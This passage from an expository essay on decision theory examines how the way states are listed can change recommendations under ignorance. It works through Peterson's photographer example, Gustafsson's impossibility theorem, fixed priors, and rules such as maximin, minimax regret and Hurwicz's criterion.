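Others found the difficulty before Peterson, but he draws an unusual conclusion from it. He keeps the principle as a permissible rule and concludes that the problem has two acceptable representations. The usual conclusion is that something is wrong with the principle. Gustafsson reports that the economist Ken Binmore considers the sensitivity fatal and asks why someone who is completely ignorant should treat duplicated states as distinct and equally probable.

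A reader who agrees with Binmore will reject the first step of Peterson's argument, the principle of insufficient reason. Without it, the photographer has no probabilities, so there are no expected values to conflict. To convince such a reader that there are rival formalizations, Peterson would need an example that doesn't use the principle. The conflicts involving the de minimis rule can't provide one, because in each of them one order is clearly better. But rejecting the principle doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. Gustafsson argues that every plausible rule for decisions under ignorance is sensitive to how the states are divided.

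### Rational relative to a representation

If the two matrices are equally reasonable, Peterson and Hansson propose an "ecumenical" answer, on which an act is rational only relative to a representation. Staying is rational relative to the 1/3–2/3 matrix, flying is rational relative to the 1/2–1/2 matrix, and there is no fact about which act is rational without qualification.

Their model is the philosopher W. V. Quine's discussion of underdetermination. Quine imagined two incompatible theories of the world that fit all possible observations equally well. A sectarian regards their own theory as true and rejects the other, while an ecumenist accepts both. Quine went back and forth between these positions.

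The analogy with Quine's two theories is weakest on what the photographer should do. The theories predict the same observations, so an engineer could use either to build a bridge and expect the same results. An ecumenist can therefore leave the choice between them open without any practical consequence. The photographer's matrices support different acts, boarding the plane and staying at home, and the photographer can't do both. Saying that each act is rational relative to one of the matrices doesn't help the photographer choose.

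The answer is more useful if it is read as a permission, so that an act is acceptable if at least one of the equally reasonable representations recommends it. Two photographers could then choose differently without either making a mistake. But the permission needs a limit. Suppose a photographer who plans to stay can pay to switch assignments with a colleague who is flying. Using the 1/2–1/2 matrix, on which flying is worth $500 more, they pay $400 to switch. They then use the 1/3–2/3 matrix, on which staying is worth $1,000 more, and pay $900 to switch back. They have lost $1,300 and are staying, as they originally planned, without having learned anything new. A defender can require the photographer to keep to one matrix throughout, but relativity to a representation doesn't by itself imply this.

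The photographer could also refuse to choose between the matrices. Peterson's format allows a representation to have several probability functions, so the photographer can merge the American columns and include both the function that gives Paris 1/3 and the one that gives it 1/2. Levi's E-admissibility then rules out neither act, since each is best according to one of the functions. A cautious photographer might compare the acts' lowest expected values, $5,000 for staying and $5,500 for flying, and go to Paris. This representation is less simple than the other two but more complete, and it may be more reasonable than both. The original matrices could still be equally reasonable, but the photographer would not need either. However, this approach requires an extra criterion, caution, which someone who only wants to maximize expected value need not accept.

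## Specifying a problem so that merging states changes nothing

The ecumenical answer allows two verdicts, but someone who specifies a decision problem for an agent usually needs one. They need the preferred act to stay the same however they list the states. Gustafsson calls this requirement State-Individuation Invariance: splitting a state into two duplicates must not change whether one act is at least as preferred as another.

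Assigning equal probabilities to the listed states violates it. In Gustafsson's example there are two acts and two states, and the numbers are utilities.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First act | 8 | 2 |
| Second act | 1 | 7 |

If each state has a probability of 1/2, the first act has an expected utility of 5 and the second has 4. If state 2 becomes two duplicate states, each of the three states gets a probability of 1/3. The first act then has an expected utility of (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4 and the second has (1 + 7 + 7)/3 = 5, so the ranking reverses.

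### Gustafsson's impossibility theorem

Gustafsson bases his claim that every plausible rule for decisions under ignorance has this problem on a theorem. No such rule can satisfy State-Individuation Invariance together with four other conditions:

- **Transitivity:** the relation "at least as preferred as" is transitive.
- **Expansion Consistency:** adding another act doesn't change the ranking of the acts already there.
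- **Pairwise State Symmetry:** if two acts differ only in that the outcomes of two states have changed places, and neither state is more probable than the other, the acts are equally preferred.
- **Strong dominance:** an act that is at least as good in every state and better in some state is preferred.

The proof begins with two states and two acts. Act A gives 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while act B gives 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. By symmetry, A and B are equally preferred. The proof then splits state 2 into 2a and 2b and adds an act C.

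| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Neither the split nor the extra act may change the ranking of A and B, so A and B are still equally preferred. B and C differ only in that the outcomes of states 1 and 2b are swapped, so they are equally preferred too. By transitivity, A and C are equally preferred. But C is as good as A in states 1 and 2b and better in 2a, so C should be preferred to A.

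Someone who is completely ignorant cannot judge how probable the states are, and so has no basis for counting 2b for less than state 1 on the grounds that it is only part of the old state 2.

Gustafsson doesn't claim to have removed the difficulty, which would disappear if there were a non-arbitrary way to list the states. He considers treating two states as distinct if and only if some possible act would have different outcomes in them. The act need not be available, because otherwise adding an act could change the list of states and with it the ranking of the other acts. For the photographer, a possible bet on New York would be enough to make New York and Los Angeles distinct states. But a bet on a single arrondissement would likewise split Paris into more than one state, and Gustafsson concedes that his proposal would probably increase the number of states enormously.

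The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a further objection in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*. He imagines someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and can win £1 by betting correctly on whether the next one is black. A raven can be some other colour in more ways than it can be black, so assigning equal probability to each way would favour betting against black, despite the evidence.

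### Fixing the probabilities first

The dependence on the list disappears if the probabilities come before it. Suppose an act has the same utility *u* in two states with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. Together, the states contribute

*p*₁*u* + *p*₂*u* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂)*u*

to the act's expected utility. The right-hand side is what the merged state contributes, and the other states contribute what they did before. Merging therefore leaves the expected utility of every act unchanged, and the ranking with it. The equation also holds if the probabilities depend on the act.

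The equation covers splitting when read from right to left. If state 2 in Gustafsson's example has probability 1/2, its duplicates could have probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. The first act is then worth 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.4 = 5, as before, and the second is still worth 4. The ranking reversed earlier because assigning 1/3 to each column raised the total probability of state 2 from 1/2 to 2/3.

Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility extends this to states whose outcomes differ. In his formula, as the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents it, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. His formula handles the case of the photographer whose New York pictures would earn an extra dollar. If the two American cities are equally likely,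 the merged entry for staying is $10,000.50. The extra dollar slightly raises the value of staying and does not change the probability of Paris.

Whoever specifies the problem must therefore supply a single probability function over the underlying possibilities. The probability of any column is then the sum of the probabilities of the possibilities it covers. The photographer needs to settle whether the probability of Paris is below 4/9, and after that, redrawing the table cannot reverse the recommendation.

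### Where the prior comes from

The algebra works for any prior, so it doesn't help in choosing one, and neither does Leonard Savage's theory. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains that Savage expected people to start with snap judgements and revise them until they were consistent. A photographer who gives Paris 1/3 when thinking about cities and 1/2 when thinking about countries would have to revise, but could settle on either number, because Savage's axioms concern consistency and not accuracy. Savage also restricted his theory to "small worlds", in which people can work through the implications of everything they might later learn, and called its use elsewhere "preposterous".

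Solomonoff induction, which gives more probability to data that short computer programs can generate, would replace the snap judgements with a calculation. The commenter who defends it on *Rival formalizations of a decision problem* intends it for a reasoner's first day in the world, before a lifetime of evidence. To apply it to the actress, someone would list the ways they might learn where she is, treat each as a stream of sense data, and estimate its probability, since no computer can calculate the exact value. The critic objects that the actress being in New York is a fact, not a sequence of symbols. Using sense data partly answers this, because a camera's output is a sequence of symbols, but the result still depends on the choice of reference machine.

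Another commenter notes that the method is accurate only to within a constant factor, which may be huge. The factor arises because a program written for one machine can run on another if a translator precedes it. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so a ten-bit translator can change a probability by a factor of up to 1,024. A much smaller factor can change the photographer's verdict. The odds of Paris against America are 1 to 2 in one matrix and 1 to 1 in the other, and a one-bit difference in program length is enough to produce that factor of two.

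The defender replies that later evidence would swamp such differences. The critic doubts this, because for any body of evidence there may be a contrived language in which the disagreement survives. Either way, the photographer's only evidence is a rumour, so the resulting probabilities depend mostly on the choice of prior.

### Rules that ignore duplicate states

The photographer could instead do without probabilities and use a rule that duplicate columns don't affect. Bradley's *Decision Theory* (2014) describes three such rules. Maximin selects the act with the best worst outcome. Minimax regret selects the act with the smallest maximum regret, where the regret of an act in a state is the difference between its outcome and the best outcome available in that state. Leonid Hurwicz's rule gives a weight *h* between 0 and 1 to an act's best outcome and the remaining weight to its worst, and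 selects the act with the highest total.

| Rule | Stay | Go to Paris | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: worst outcome | $0 | $5,000 | Go |
| Minimax regret: largest regret | $5,000 | $4,000 | Go |
| Hurwicz: weighted total | 10,000*h* | 5,000 + 1,000*h* | Stay only if *h* > 5/9 |

Staying has a regret of $5,000 if the actress is in Paris, and flying has a regret of $4,000 if she is in America. Merging Los Angeles and New York doesn't change these figures, because every act keeps the same best outcome, worst outcome and largest regret when a duplicate column is removed.

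Hurwicz's threshold of 5/9 is the earlier threshold of 4/9 in another form, since 5/9 = 1 − 4/9. Both acts have their best outcome if the actress is in America, so *h* has the same effect as the probability that she is there. The number of columns doesn't affect *h*, but a photographer with no basis for a probability has no obvious basis for *h* either.

### What these rules cost

Hurwicz derived his focus on best and worst outcomes from more basic conditions. One is a coarse-graining condition. If each of two acts has the same outcome in both of two states, the ranking of the acts must not depend on whether those states are listed separately or merged into one. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives a short version of the proof in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*. An example of Bradley's shows the implications. A traveller can take a bus or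 a car, and doesn't know how heavy the traffic will be.

| | Heavy traffic | Medium traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Car | −2 | 1 | 1 |

If a third act has utilities 1, 1 and −2, then it and the bus each have the same utility in heavy traffic as in medium traffic, so the traveller may merge those states. The bus then has utilities −2 and 1, and the third act has 1 and −2, so by symmetry they are equally good. The third act is also as good as the car, which has the same utilities in a different order. The bus is therefore as good as the car, although the car is better in medium traffic and never worse. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule both give this result, which Bradley regards as a mistake.

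One obvious repair, leximin, breaks ties between worst outcomes by comparing the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on. It ranks the car higher, but it depends on how someone lists the states, as Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008) point out in *Characterizing cautious choice*. In Gustafsson's proof, leximin ranks A and B equally when there are two states. After the split, the second-worst outcome is 1 for A and 2 for B, so leximin ranks B higher.

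Pettigrew's own repair, in *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), gives a weight to every outcome from worst to best. If all the weights are positive, the car wins. But the rule needs as many weights as there are states, so splitting a state requires new weights. With equal weights, the rule is the same as assigning equal probabilities. Mosquera and colleagues instead defend maximin. They distinguish cautious choice, which aims to avoid disasters, from the search for the best act, and don't think caution has to exclude dominated acts.

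Minimax regret also favors the car, but it violates Expansion Consistency. Suppose the photographer could also hire an assistant, which would earn them $12,000 if the actress is in America and lose them $3,000 if she is in Paris. The best outcome in America is now $12,000, so the largest regret is $6,000 for flying, $5,000 for staying and $8,000 for hiring. Adding the option to hire therefore makes the rule recommend staying, even though it does not recommend hiring.

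The mathematician John Milnor compared rules of this kind by their axioms. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, began the study in a RAND memorandum, and the published version followed in 1954. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, list the axioms he used for maximin:

- **Ordering:** the ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
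- **Symmetry:** the labels of acts and states don't matter.
- **Domination:** an act that is better in every state is preferred.
- **Continuity:** small changes in payoffs don't cause sudden reversals of strict preferences.
- **Row adjunction:** new acts don't change the ranking of old ones.
- **Column duplication:** adding a copy of an existing state changes nothing.
- **Convexity:** randomizing between two equally good acts is at least as good as choosing either.

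Only maximin satisfies all seven. Column duplication, together with symmetry and domination, makes everything between an act's best and worst outcomes irrelevant. Convexity then makes the best outcome irrelevant too. Minimax regret satisfies column duplication but only a weaker form of row adjunction. The weaker form doesn't cover new acts that are uniquely best in some state, as hiring the assistant is in America.

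Puppe and Schlag also find that Milnor's result requires the possible payoffs in different states to overlap. The photographer's table has no overlap, since the payoffs are $0 and $5,000 in Paris and $6,000 and $10,000 in America. If no other payoffs are possible, the photographer can satisfy all seven axioms while ignoring Paris and comparing only the worst outcomes in America, in which case they should stay. The axioms therefore give a definite verdict only if the problem's specification also includes which payoffs are possible in each state, even those that no available act produces.

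### Are there any decisions under ignorance?

Schwarz rejects the whole approach. He thinks that agents can always assign probabilities, even if only vague ones, and that every rule for deciding without them is terrible. In his example against maximin, two people find a plastic bag in a park. One offers the other £1,000,000 unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with "R.H.S." written on it in green ink, in which case the other must pay a penny. Maximin recommends refusing, because the worst outcome of accepting is the loss of a penny.

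Minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule can give the right answer for that offer, but they fail if the stakes change. Suppose the deal pays £1,000,000 if the tetrahedron is there and costs £400,000 if it isn't. The maximum regret is £400,000 for accepting and £1,000,000 for refusing, so minimax regret recommends accepting. Hurwicz's rule does too if *h* is above 2/7. Nobody should take that bet, because the tetrahedron is so improbable.

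These examples are strong evidence that people have probabilities even for odd events they have never considered. They are weaker evidence about the photographer, since vague probabilities for Paris could easily range from below 4/9 to above it. Schwarz is more sympathetic to assigning equal probabilities to states only when the evidence is neutral between them, an idea he takes from Roger White. He adds that this is no longer really a rule for ignorance, because agents following it must form degrees of belief before they act.

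Given the failures of these rules, Bradley suspects that people ask too much of a theory of decisions under ignorance, and that rationality may permit many choices in such cases. That is plausible for the photographer, but it means giving up the single verdict that the specification was supposed to provide.

### Which acts and outcomes to list

A fixed prior and a rule that ignores duplicates both keep the verdict the same when the list of states changes, but neither determines which acts belong in the table. If a colleague would pay the photographer $7,000 for the rumour, selling it beats staying and flying in both of Peterson's matrices. The matrices then no longer conflict, provided someone thinks to list the sale as an act.

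The level of detail in the outcomes also matters. Suppose that the $6,000 for flying when the actress is in America is the average of a coin toss that yields either a $12,000 commission or nothing. Listing the two results separately leaves the expected value of flying unchanged. But the worst outcome of flying is now $0, so maximin no longer ranks flying above staying. The largest regret for flying rises to $10,000, so minimax regret now recommends staying.

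Even with a fixed prior, a more detailed description can change the utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that in Savage's theory, outcomes must include everything that matters to their value. For example, "drinking lemonade" is too vague if lemonade is better in hot weather. If missing the actress in Paris would bring regret as bad as losing $4,000, staying when she is there is worth −$4,000 instead of $0. With Paris at 1/3, staying is then worth about $5,333 and flying about $5,667, so the photographer should fly. But unlimited redescription could make any choice look rational. Some philosophers therefore restrict which differences can count, while others accept this consequence and use expected utility theory to describe people's beliefs and desires instead of judging them.

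Bradley thinks some representations are better than others but many are permissible, so a good theory should tolerate different ways of framing a problem. A useful frame includes features that affect the choice and that the decision maker can judge. Someone who can't estimate the chance of rain gains little from a table with columns for the weather. By this standard, neither cities nor countries are good columns for the photographer. Better columns would use something the photographer can judge, such as whether the actress has a film to promote in Europe.

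Someone specifying a problem may also overlook a relevant state. Savage's theory doesn't settle whether the states should be all the logically possible ones, those that a modeller recognizes, or those that the decision maker recognizes. Reverse Bayesianism is a proposal to keep the ratios between the old probabilities when a new possibility comes to light. If the photographer learns that the actress might be in London, the probabilities of Paris and America stay in the ratio 1 to 2 or 1 to 1, whichever the photographer had before. The proposal doesn't determine how much probability London should get.
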